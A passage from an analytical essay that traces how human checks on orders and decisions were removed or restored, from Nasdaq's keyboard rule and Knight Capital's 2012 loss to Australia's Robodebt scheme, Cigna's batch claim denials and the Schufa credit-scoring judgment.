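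Diamond and Kuan (2017) also link the rule, which took effect in 2007, to trading moving away from the NYSE. They consider the NYSE the cheaper and less volatile venue and conclude that the change hurt investors. They base their explanation on who owned each market and what those owners wanted. Ownership was changing at the NYSE too. In March 2006 it completed its purchase of Archipelago, an electronic rival. WatersTechnology's *SEC Blesses NYSE, Arca Merger* (2006) described the purchase as a boost to the NYSE's hybrid plans. When the SEC (2006) announced its approval of the Hybrid Market two weeks after the purchase, its chairman, Christopher Cox, said that the major exchanges now answered to public shareholders.

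The order of events is the best argument that the SEC's rule did not force the NYSE to automate. The exchange filed its plan before the SEC formally proposed the rule, and finished the main rollout before the rule took effect. But the SEC had already been discussing market reform with the industry, and the exchange spent two years fitting its plan to the rule. The NYSE would probably have automated more of its trading anyway, but the rule made it much harder to automate only partly and leave the large orders to people.

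On balance, the SEC's decision compelled the NYSE to change, in the sense that it made the old floor commercially unworkable. Much of the pressure came from competition, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect, but the SEC had previously limited that competition and knowingly removed the limit. It could have kept the limit. The commissioners adopted Regulation NMS by three votes to two, and one of the dissenters, Paul Atkins, now chairs the SEC.

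Atkins has since moved to undo the rule. Gillison (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap ‘order protection rule’*, that the SEC voted unanimously on 11 June 2026 to propose scrapping it, saying it raised costs and complexity and was no longer necessary. The proposal would also remove related definitions, according to WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026). Gayed (2026), in the investment newsletter article *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges*, cites a senior SEC official who expected the repeal in the first quarter of 2027. If the rule is repealed, an exchange could put people back in charge of its trades without losing any legal protection, but it would have to find investors willing to accept slower trades.

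## How orders came to reach the market without a person checking them, 1987 to 2014

An exchange can match orders by computer and still receive every order from a person. On American markets in the 1980s, two people usually handled each order. A trader entered it, and a broker checked it before sending it to the exchange, because the broker had to pay if the client could not. By 2009, software entered the orders in much of the market, and many brokers had stopped checking them. Several exchanges had written rules requiring manual entry, which they repealed on known dates. Brokers gave up their check through private contracts, and in 2010 the SEC required them to restore it as software.

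### A machine that typed

In 1987, Thomas Peterffy, who later founded the brokerage firm Interactive Brokers, had a computer that chose trades and sent them to Nasdaq without anyone touching the keys. His engineers had connected it by cutting into the wiring of a Nasdaq terminal. In an interview carried by Public Radio Tulsa (2015), Peterffy recalled that a Nasdaq official came to see the setup and later called to say that all orders had to come through the keyboard. Peterffy had a week to comply, so his team built a machine with rubber fingers that typed the computer's orders. The machine typed very fast on busy days, and it satisfied Nasdaq's rules, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2012).

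The story rests on Peterffy's own recollection. If it is accurate, Nasdaq's rule required orders to be typed on a keyboard but did not require a person to type them. Whoever wrote the rule probably assumed that anyone typing an order would also read it, but Peterffy's machine typed the orders and nobody read them.

### Nasdaq's limits on automatic quotes

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which then owned Nasdaq, also limited how far dealers could automate their quotes. FINRA's *Notice to Members 98-05* describes the rule for exchange-listed stocks, which the SEC approved in November 1997. The rule barred dealers from using a system that tracked the best market price and moved their own quote away from it "without any cognizable human intervention".

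A dealer might want such a system because the rules required dealers to quote continuously, even when they would rather not trade. A quote slightly worse than the best one met the requirement and attracted few customers. But every such system sent a new quote whenever the best price moved. The NASD feared that this traffic would overload Nasdaq's computers, and it wanted a person involved mainly to slow the quotes down.

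Even then, a person only had to make "a physical, cognizable entry", such as typing a price into the dealer's own system, which could then forward it to Nasdaq automatically. The 1997 version also let computers match or improve on the best price without a person entering it. The SEC had pressed for this change because it thought the old ban put dealers who relied on technology at a disadvantage.

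Nasdaq asked to drop the remaining limits on computer-generated quotes once it could buy more capacity. The SEC approved the change for exchange-listed stocks on 17 November 2004, having received no comments and knowing of no harm from the exemptions it had granted since 2000 (SEC, 2004). Early in 2005 Nasdaq also dropped the requirement that dealers get its permission to use such quotes in its own stocks. According to SEC (2005), Nasdaq had never found reason to refuse an application, and had learned more from talking to the firms' programmers and traders than from the paperwork. It kept the power to restrict automated activity temporarily if its systems were in danger.

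These were confirming decisions. Dealers already used elaborate quoting software, and the permission that Nasdaq abolished had become a formality.

### Options exchanges ban orders made by machine

Options exchanges had a different reason for wanting a person to enter each order. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price, so its value moves with the share's. A single stock may have dozens of options, and when the stock moves, the market makers (the dealers who quote option prices) have to update every quote. Suppose a market maker offers an option at $2.10, and a jump in the stock makes it worth $2.35. A customer's program that detects the stale price can buy 20 contracts, each covering 100 shares, and gain $500 at the market maker's expense. A customer who had to read a screen and type the order would often be too late.

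The International Securities Exchange (ISE), the first fully electronic options exchange in the United States, had a rule against such programs from the start. Under Rule 717(f), members could not enter orders "created and communicated electronically without manual input". Manual input included typing the terms into an order screen or selecting a displayed order to trade against. Customers of online brokers were unaffected because they typed their own orders. Programs could also send orders that improved on the exchange's best price, since these added competition and did not exploit a stale quote.

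The SEC let the rule stand when it registered the ISE on 24 February 2000. It shared critics' concern that the rule would hold back automated customers who might compete with market makers. But the exchange depended on market makers to supply prices, and it already gave customers' orders priority over theirs. The SEC wrote that it was "unable to conclude" that the rule broke the law, and that the rule might need review in light of experience.

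One of the critics was the Chicago Board Options Exchange (CBOE), which argued that the SEC had rejected similar proposals before. Two weeks before the SEC's decision, the CBOE had applied for a similar rule of its own. The SEC approved that rule, Rule 6.8A, on 12 September 2000 in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2000). It was narrower, because it barred machine-made orders only from the exchange's electronic routing system, and only if they would have qualified for automatic execution. A customer could still telephone such an order to the trading floor, where a broker would call it out to the crowd.

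Both exchanges wanted to protect their market makers, and neither presented manual entry as a way to catch mistakes. Susquehanna, a professional options trading firm, was the only firm to comment on the CBOE's plan, and it supported the rule. It worried that a trader could have a program prepare an order and a person press a single key to make it count as manual. The CBOE agreed that this could defeat the rule's purpose and said it could clarify the rule later.

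### Three repeals in seventeen months

In May 2003 the Philadelphia Stock Exchange asked the SEC to let it drop its own ban. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rule Change* (2003) summarises the two letters that followed. Interactive Brokers, Peterffy's firm, supported repeal. It argued that the ban was hard to enforce, protected only traders who had not invested in good systems, and made errors more likely by encouraging firms to add unnecessary manual steps.

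Susquehanna opposed repealing the ban and wanted a stricter rule. It argued that without the ban, programs would instantly trade against any mistaken or outdated quote, and market makers would respond by offering to trade in smaller amounts. It also complained about "queue-trading", which was much like Peterffy's typing machine. A program found the mistaken quote and prepared the order, but a person pressed the one key needed to send it.

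The SEC sided with the Philadelphia exchange on 16 October 2003. It expected faster trading and a narrower gap between buying and selling prices, and it noted that the exchange had promised to watch how market makers fared. The other two exchanges followed.

| Exchange | SEC order or notice | Procedure | Exchange's main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philadelphia | 16 October 2003 | SEC approval after public comment | Better systems had reduced the risk to market makers |
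| CBOE | 12 January 2005 | Effective when filed | Market makers could now manage their exposure quickly |
| ISE | 23 March 2005 | Effective when filed | The ban was unnecessary, and the other two had ended theirs |

The CBOE and the ISE both used a procedure for "non-controversial" changes, which take effect without an approval order, although the SEC can cancel them within 60 days. The CBOE cited Philadelphia's repeal, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2005). The ISE, which had already relaxed its rule in August 2004, cited both earlier repeals, according to the SEC's notice of the ISE's change (2005). The SEC waived the usual 30-day wait because the ISE's proposal raised nothing new. On 1 April the ISE told its members in a circular, *Elimination of Rule 717(f) (Electronic Orders)* (2005), that no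 restrictions on machine-made orders remained.

Each of the three repeals removed a human step on a known date, at a named exchange and for a stated reason. All three allowed automation without requiring it, so traders could still type their orders. The SEC had a real choice in 2003, when it had a letter from an opponent to consider. By 2005 it would have had trouble explaining why Chicago should keep a rule that Philadelphia had dropped, so the first decision made the next two easier. The repeals removed little protection, because the exchanges had adopted the rules to delay fast customers, and a person who only pressed a key was not examining the order.

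### Orders under the broker's name

A broker's check was a more serious safeguard. Only members of an exchange may send orders to it, so everyone else trades through a member broker, and each order carries that broker's identifier. Because the broker was responsible for the trade, a clerk or trader at the brokerage would look at a client's order before sending it and might question an obvious mistake.

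Brokers first moved this check into their own software. With direct market access, a client's orders passed through the broker's computers, which could reject any that broke a limit. Sponsored access went further by letting orders bypass the broker's systems and reach the exchange under the broker's identifier. Some brokers had an outside company filter these orders. Others used no filter, which traders called unfiltered or "naked" access. The client promised by contract to obey the rules and stay within agreed limits, and the broker found out afterwards what the client had done.

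Sponsorship dates back to at least March 1998, when the SEC published a Nasdaq proposal that listed the ability to sponsor access among the incentives for certain market makers (SEC 1998). High-speed trading made it much more attractive. A filter delayed each order only slightly, but that delay could make a trader lose a race to the same price. Clients who traded millions of shares a day could take their business to a broker who agreed to switch the filter off.

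The consultancy Aite Group estimated that by 2009 sponsored access accounted for about half of daily trading volume in American shares, and unfiltered access for 38%. The SEC cited both estimates when it proposed to act. The exact shares are uncertain, but even half of 38% would have been a large part of the market.

Of the changes on American markets, this one comes closest to diffuse accumulation. Each broker decided only about its own clients, in contracts that outsiders did not see, and nobody decided that more than a third of trading should go unchecked. A broker that refused would mostly have sent the client to a rival. Brokers knew they were giving up the check, because the contracts covered it. Kulveit and colleagues' description of many small shifts fits the market as a whole better than it fits any single firm.

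Some brokers disliked unfiltered access. Lime Brokerage, which served high-speed traders, warned the SEC in 2009 that a faulty program could send 1,000 orders a second. If the broker took two minutes to notice, the program would have sent 120,000 orders, worth $2.4 billion at 1,000 shares an order and $20 a share. In January 2010 the SEC proposed ending unfiltered access. Its chairman, Mary Schapiro, compared the practice to giving your car keys to a friend who has no licence.

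### The crash of 6 May 2010

Less than four months later, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. That September, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published their joint account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The account starts with an order that a person had chosen to execute through an algorithm.

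At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May, a large fund began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The fund used an algorithm that aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In the previous twelve months, the fund had sold at least as many contracts in one day through a mixture of manual trading and algorithms that took account of price and time as well as volume. That sale took more than five hours, while the one on 6 May took about 20 minutes.

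The regulators' explanation depends on the difference between volume and demand. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the algorithm aims to sell 1,800 in the next. If high-speed traders buy some of these and quickly trade them back and forth among themselves, volume may rise to 60,000. The algorithm will then aim to sell 5,400, even though no new investor has arrived. Something like this happened shortly before prices hit bottom. In 14 seconds, high-speed traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

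At 2:45:28 p.m. the futures exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, but the disruption had already spread to individual shares. Many firms had programmed their systems to stop trading when prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data and decide whether to resume. So many stopped at once that the only prices left for some orders were "stub quotes", placeholder prices such as one cent that dealers posted only to meet an obligation to quote. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from their value moments earlier. The exchanges later cancelled these trades.

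A person watching the sale that afternoon might have slowed it when the price began to slide, as the fund's earlier, partly manual sale suggests. But when firms paused their systems to give people time to think, they also withdrew the offers to buy that had been holding prices up. Each pause made sense for the firm, but together the pauses left some shares with no real buyers.

The futures exchange, CME, disputed the official account, arguing that the fund's sales were too small a part of the trading to explain the collapse. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from his parents' house in west London, with placing large orders for the same futures contract while intending to cancel them, including on the day of the crash. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to this practice, known as spoofing. How much he contributed to the crash is still in dispute.

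Unfiltered access did not cause the crash in any of these accounts, but the crash made it harder to argue that fast markets could regulate themselves. Peterffy also had doubts by then. In a 2010 speech to exchange executives in Paris, quoted in *Present at the Creation*, he warned that technology and new products had developed "more quickly than our capacity to understand or control them".

### Rule 15c3-5 restores the check as software

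The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, on 3 November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. It covers any broker with direct access to an exchange or a similar trading system, and any broker who lets others use that access. Before an order reaches the market, the broker's controls must:

- stop it if it would take the client, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance;
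- reject it if its price or size is outside set limits, or if it appears to duplicate another order;
- stop it if it breaks a rule that has to be met before entry, or if the client may not trade that security;
- keep out anyone the broker has not authorised.

The broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", though a narrow exception lets another registered broker take on some of the regulatory checks. A client's promise is no longer enough. The broker's surveillance staff must receive trade reports immediately, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

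The SEC's decision made unfiltered access unlawful, so brokers had to check orders. It is unusual among these cases because it restored a check that had been lost. Brokers had abandoned the check over about a decade, and the SEC made them all bring it back within months. The SEC did not require clerks to do the checking again, since nobody could read thousands of orders a second. Software now compares each order with a limit, and people decide what the limit should be, who may change it and what happens when an order exceeds it.

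The SEC's rule restored the part of the broker's judgement that someone could write down in advance, such as a price limit that reliably catches an order at ten times the market price. A clerk might also have wondered why a cautious pension fund was suddenly buying shares in a mining company, even if the order was within every limit.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, which handled a large share of American retail investors' orders, was already subject to the Market Access Rule when it lost more than $460 million in one morning. The SEC's order against the firm, published in October 2013, traces the loss to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

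Knight's routing software, SMARS, received large "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders that it sent to various markets. One of its functions, Power Peg, had a counter that stopped it from sending child orders once the parent was complete. The failure developed in stages:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code in place.
2. In 2005 it moved the counter to an earlier point in SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked properly.
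3. In July 2012 it wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a marker attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. From 27 July a technician installed the new code on SMARS's eight servers but missed one. No second person checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required anyone to.
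5. On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new retail orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because nothing told it that the parent orders were complete.

In the 45 minutes after trading opened at 9:30, Knight's software made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving over 397 million shares, while processing 212 parent orders. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others short (without owning them). It lost an average of about $10 million a minute.

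People at Knight had some chance to prevent this. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived. After trading went wrong, employees tried to fix the system while it was running. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which switched on Power Peg there too and increased the losses.

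Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but nothing connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. Another system displayed the firm's positions after each trade, but it relied on a person to watch the screen and raised no automatic alarm about the firm's overall exposure. Knight also had no control at the last step to compare the orders leaving SMARS with those that had come in, which would have exposed the fault.

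Investors rescued Knight within days with $400 million, and a rival, Getco, merged with it the following year. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the Market Access Rule. It also faulted the firm's annual certification, in which the chief executive had not stated that the controls complied with the rule.

A person approving each order could hardly have prevented Knight's loss, because the software traded about 1,500 times a second. A second technician might well have prevented it by comparing the eight servers. When software sends the orders, a person's approval is most useful before the software starts, but Knight did not require that approval in July 2012.

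### Human supervision since 2014

The SEC responded to this and other failures with Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), which it adopted in November 2014. It applies to exchanges, clearing houses and the larger alternative trading systems, and replaced a mostly voluntary scheme that dated from 1989. These organisations must test their systems, plan for breakdowns, review their technology every year, and tell the SEC promptly when something serious goes wrong. The regulation doesn't cover most brokers, including those in Knight's line of business. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

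American brokers still work mainly under the Market Access Rule. In 2017 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises them, also began requiring some people who work on trading algorithms to register as securities traders and pass an exam. The requirement covers anyone at a member firm who is primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing an algorithm, or who supervises that work from day to day.

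European Union rules that took effect in January 2018 are more specific about when a person has to act. Someone designated by senior management must authorise each new trading algorithm and each substantial update before a firm uses it. The firm must also have automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and a way to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. The trader in charge of the algorithm and a separate risk team must both monitor it in real time. Alerts must reach them within five seconds of a problem, which is long enough for more than 7,000 trades at the rate Knight was trading.

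## Human checks lost out of public view: Robodebt, Cigna and Schufa, 2015 to 2023

The FAA, HUD and the SEC published the rules that let machines replace a person's check, and the public could usually submit objections. In three later cases, nobody announced the change. Australia's welfare agency stopped investigating suspected overpayments before it demanded the money back. According to former employees, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna refused claims without reading them. German lenders relied on a credit score whose formula they did not know. Outsiders found out because people received debts, bills and refusals that made no sense to them.

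### How Australian officers checked an overpayment

Most Australian income support depends on what the recipient earns each fortnight. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, compared the earnings recipients declared with the annual totals employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch did not prove an overpayment, so officers investigated the most suspicious cases, about 20,000 a year. An officer read the file and contacted the recipient. If that did not explain the difference, the officer had to get detailed pay records from the employer before the department could claim a debt. This description comes from the 2023 final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. A law blog reproduces the report's overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

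Officers seldom averaged a person's income over several fortnights, and when they did, the recipient had usually agreed that the pay had been steady. Under the scheme that Australians came to call Robodebt, averaging became the normal way to calculate a debt. The department asked the recipient to go online and explain the mismatch. If the recipient did not reply, could not find old payslips or simply confirmed the annual total, the system spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole tax year. It then treated the average as the person's actual earnings for each fortnight.

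Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar the recipient earns above $100 in that fortnight. (The rates are invented, and all sums in this case are in Australian dollars.) Mia earns $2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, $26,000 in total. She then loses her job, claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights and correctly declares that she is earning nothing.

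| Each fortnight on benefit | Actual | Averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $450 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $50 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to $5,850. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, so Mia could get a demand for $6,435 when she owed nothing. Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme, was in a similar position. She had worked full time for the first half of the tax year and claimed a student benefit only in the second.

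Averaging gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but very few recipients did. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the government's data for the Royal Commission, wrote on Austaxpolicy that among recipients with earnings, fewer than 3% of those on youth payments and around 5% of those on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income over the year. In 2014, before the scheme began, DHS compared averaged debts with debts that staff had worked out by hand and found that just over 95% differed.

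### Who decided, and what Cabinet was told

In June 2014, DHS's compliance branch, which was under pressure to review more cases, proposed wider use of averaging. The two officials who developed the plan believed the law allowed it, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*. The Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for the legislation, disagreed. Late that year its lawyers advised that a debt calculated from averages might not be consistent with the law.

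*Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's later investigation of six people involved, dates the next steps. On 12 February 2015 DHS sent Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister, a proposal that included a warning that the plan would need a change in the law. Morrison signed it on 20 February, agreeing that the two departments should develop the plan and work on the legal changes. By 3 March the draft for Cabinet no longer mentioned averaging. It stated that no legislation was necessary and that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved the measure on 25 March.

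A named body made this decision on a known date, but the Royal Commission concluded that ministers who had not followed the plan's development were likely to misunderstand what they were approving. The plan called for 866,857 reviews covering three tax years, which would have taken officers about 43 years at the old rate. A minister who knew that rate could have worked out that officers would not investigate these cases as they had before, but not what would replace the investigation.

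DHS then removed the check in two steps. From 1 July 2015, officers still handled the cases, but if a recipient did not respond, they could raise a debt from averaged income without contacting the employer. In a trial in May and June, about 60% of recipients had not responded. The online system began on a small scale in July 2016 and was meant to remove most of the officers from the process too. From September it sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as officers had once investigated in a year.

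At least one officer noticed the first step. Colleen Taylor, who worked in compliance, raised her concerns with supervisors in 2016. Early in 2017 she wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of DHS, who had just assured staff that the department had not changed how it assessed income. Taylor described "a very dramatic change within the last 18 months", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. That dates the change to mid-2015, almost exactly when it happened.

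The 2004 protocol for matching tax and welfare data provided for manual review of mismatches, and nobody repealed it when the reviews stopped. Officials looked at it again only when journalists asked for a copy in late 2016 and early 2017, and realised that it did not describe the new system. By then, the department had not followed the protocol for well over a year.

In early 2017, after a wave of complaints, the human services minister, Alan Tudge, added a manual step before the system could calculate a debt from averages. This put a person back into the process but didn't change the method, and DHS went on using averages in roughly 52% to 66% of debts over the next three financial years. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission, which called "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm. That is a fair description of 2016, but a human check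 protects people only if the person checking is allowed to look for better evidence and act on it. In 2015, officers had also produced false debts by hand, because their instructions told them to accept an average as evidence.

Competition played no part in this, since DHS had no rival that could have taken its clients. Officials at DSS, Morrison or a properly informed Cabinet could have stopped the plan by accepting a smaller budget saving. Robodebt is therefore weak evidence for the competitive mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

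### Legal warnings, 2014 to 2019

Lawyers and tribunal members told the two departments repeatedly that averages could not prove a debt.

| Date | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | DSS lawyers doubted that averaging fitted the law | The proposal to Cabinet left averaging out |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member ruled that averaging was too little evidence for a debt | DHS did not appeal and kept averaging |
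| August 2018 | The law firm Clayton Utz advised in draft that averaging was not permissible | DSS paid the bill and left the advice as a draft |
| March 2019 | The government's own solicitors found no basis for it in statute | DHS took five months to put the question to the Solicitor-General |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General confirmed that averages alone could not establish a debt | The responsible minister learned of it five weeks later |

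The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so people could not use earlier wins in their own appeals. When someone won, DHS corrected that person's debt and continued the scheme. Even in court, it tried to avoid a ruling. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in 2019, DHS recalculated it from other evidence and reduced it to zero.

On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income, and it closed the scheme in June 2020. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese spoke of more than 500,000 victims, which presumably includes people whose debts the government cancelled before they had paid anything. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation.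 The scheme was meant to save $4.77 billion but cost about $565 million more than it recovered. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debts, and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

### Cigna's doctors and the 1.2-second denial

In many American states, a health insurer's doctor has to review a claim before the insurer can refuse it as medically unnecessary. Typically a nurse screens the claim, then a staff doctor called a medical director decides. In 2023 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that Cigna had reduced the doctor's role to signing refusals.

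Cigna's PXDX system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") uses software to compare each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepts for particular illnesses. If the procedure does not match the diagnosis, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who signs the denials in batches. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who estimated that 50 claims took ten seconds.

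Company records showed that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, they would have needed 25,000 hours, the work of around 70 full-time doctors over those two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that period.

Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete". It said it had built PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings, and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It also said that, because the review came after treatment, nobody went without care. It declined to explain further. Former Cigna doctors said the figures in the company's spreadsheet were all denials. ProPublica could not establish how many claims the software approved, so its figures show how Cigna refused claims but not what share it refused.

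Before PXDX, it seems that doctors mostly did not read these claims carefully. Former executives said that a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, and Alan Muney, the doctor who led the work on PXDX after Cigna recruited him in 2010, said it had been cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. The rule that a doctor must review a refusal had protected patients by making refusal expensive. PXDX made refusals cheap while doctors still signed them, so patients with small claims lost that protection.

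Cigna made this change deliberately. A former official who helped to conceive the system said that executives thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone" and sent it to the legal department, which approved it. Cigna later extended the system. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage that it had until then paid for in every case without looking at the file. A presentation estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or some $135 per denial. It also predicted "a negative customer experience". Cigna added the test. Someone at the company therefore weighed the estimated effects of at least this addition, while a patient would have noticed only that the insurer had become less generous.

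FHA had let software approve a mortgage but kept a person for refusals. Cigna did nearly the opposite, and it estimated that 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX denial. The rate was even lower across the industry. According to federal data reported by PBS, insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021, and customers appealed about 0.2% of them. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose case opened ProPublica's story, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for his $350 blood test. Cigna rejected his first appeal, but seven months after the test, an outside reviewer ruled that it had been necessary.

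Two Cigna members, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued in federal court in California in 2023. They argued that Cigna had broken a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim, The Hospitalist reported. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed. At that stage a court asks whether the allegations would break the law if true, so the ruling did not settle how Cigna's doctors had worked. Since January 2025, California law has required a licensed professional to make decisions about medical necessity and has barred insurers from leaving them to artificial intelligence. A doctor's signature on a batch of claims might still appear to satisfy such a law unless regulators also ask what the doctor looked at.

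### Schufa and the European right to a human decision

European law has tried to deal with human sign-off that is only nominal. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A 1995 directive already contained a similar right, so European lenders could not freely remove people from these decisions even before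 the GDPR.

The word "solely" left an obvious way round the rule, because a lender could have software produce a score and an employee act on it. Schufa, Germany's largest credit bureau, sells scores that predict whether someone will repay. After a lender refused a loan to a woman called OQ in the court papers, she asked Schufa what data it held on her and how it had scored her. Schufa gave her the score and a general outline of how it was calculated, but kept the weight of each factor secret and said that the lenders, not Schufa, made the decisions. The data protection authority in the state of Hesse declined to intervene, and OQ took the authority to court in Wiesbaden.

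The Wiesbaden judges saw a gap in the law that could leave OQ unable to get an explanation from anyone. Schufa knew how it had calculated the score but said it had decided nothing, while the lender that had made the decision could not explain the score. The judges asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the score itself could count as the decision.

On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score could itself count as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led a bank to refuse a loan in almost every case. It also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised Schufa's scoring as an exception.

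The judgment makes effective control legally relevant but sets no threshold for it. Two lenders might each have staff review 1,000 applicants with low scores, with staff at the first approving five and staff at the second approving 200. The first lender is surely drawing strongly on the score and the second may not be, although both employ people to make the decision. A regulator would need records of how often staff overrode the score to tell the two apart. Such overrides were also used to measure a loan officer's influence when scorecards were on paper.

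Nobody had to establish when German loan officers stopped using their own judgement, and the Court of Justice did not try to. Each bank could have reached that point separately, by tightening a cut-off or allowing fewer exceptions, without any change in the law. Of the three cases, Schufa comes closest to a gradual build-up of small, separate changes. But the evidence is thin, and some banks may well have internal memos that ended officers' discretion on a particular day.

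A second judgment, in February 2025, concerned an Austrian mobile phone company that had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used the personal data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A firm that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the firm's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

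Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened the rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main provisions on this took effect in February 2026, lets organisations make most significant decisions by software alone, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. For most decisions, a person must therefore be available to step in afterwards but need not sign off first. The act defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement", so a decision that someone signed after 1.2 seconds would probably still count as solely automated.

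The European Commission proposed a smaller change in November 2025, which would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. Both the British act and the European proposal are permitting decisions, and legislators and the public could read them before they took effect.

### The evidence each inquiry needed

A few pages of the Federal Register show what HUD decided in 1998, who signed the rule and what the only objector wrote. Investigators had to work much harder to establish what happened with Robodebt, and the first of them reached the wrong conclusion.

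The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the government, opened an investigation in early 2017 and asked DSS for its legal advice. DSS first sent only a new opinion that supported averaging. When the Ombudsman's staff found a reference to earlier doubts in a document from DHS, DSS handed over the 2014 advice but falsely said that DHS had since changed its plan. The Ombudsman relied on the departments' own account and reported in April 2017 that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. The report made the decision harder to find, and ministers cited it for the next two years as proof that the scheme was sound.

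The Royal Commission could compel people to give evidence. The government produced over 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses testified, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Successive drafts of the proposal were among the most useful evidence. In January 2015, Mark Withnell, a senior DHS manager, removed the words "averaging" and "smoothing" and the mention of the need for new legislation, and a DHS deputy secretary sent that version to DSS. The Royal Commission could compare the drafts and the emails that carried them to trace, almost day by day, how the legal problem disappeared from the proposal. It had less evidence where officials had only talked. Nobody took minutes when the two departments discussed the idea in October 2014. The Royal Commission therefore recommended, among other things, a standard for documenting important decisions and discussions.

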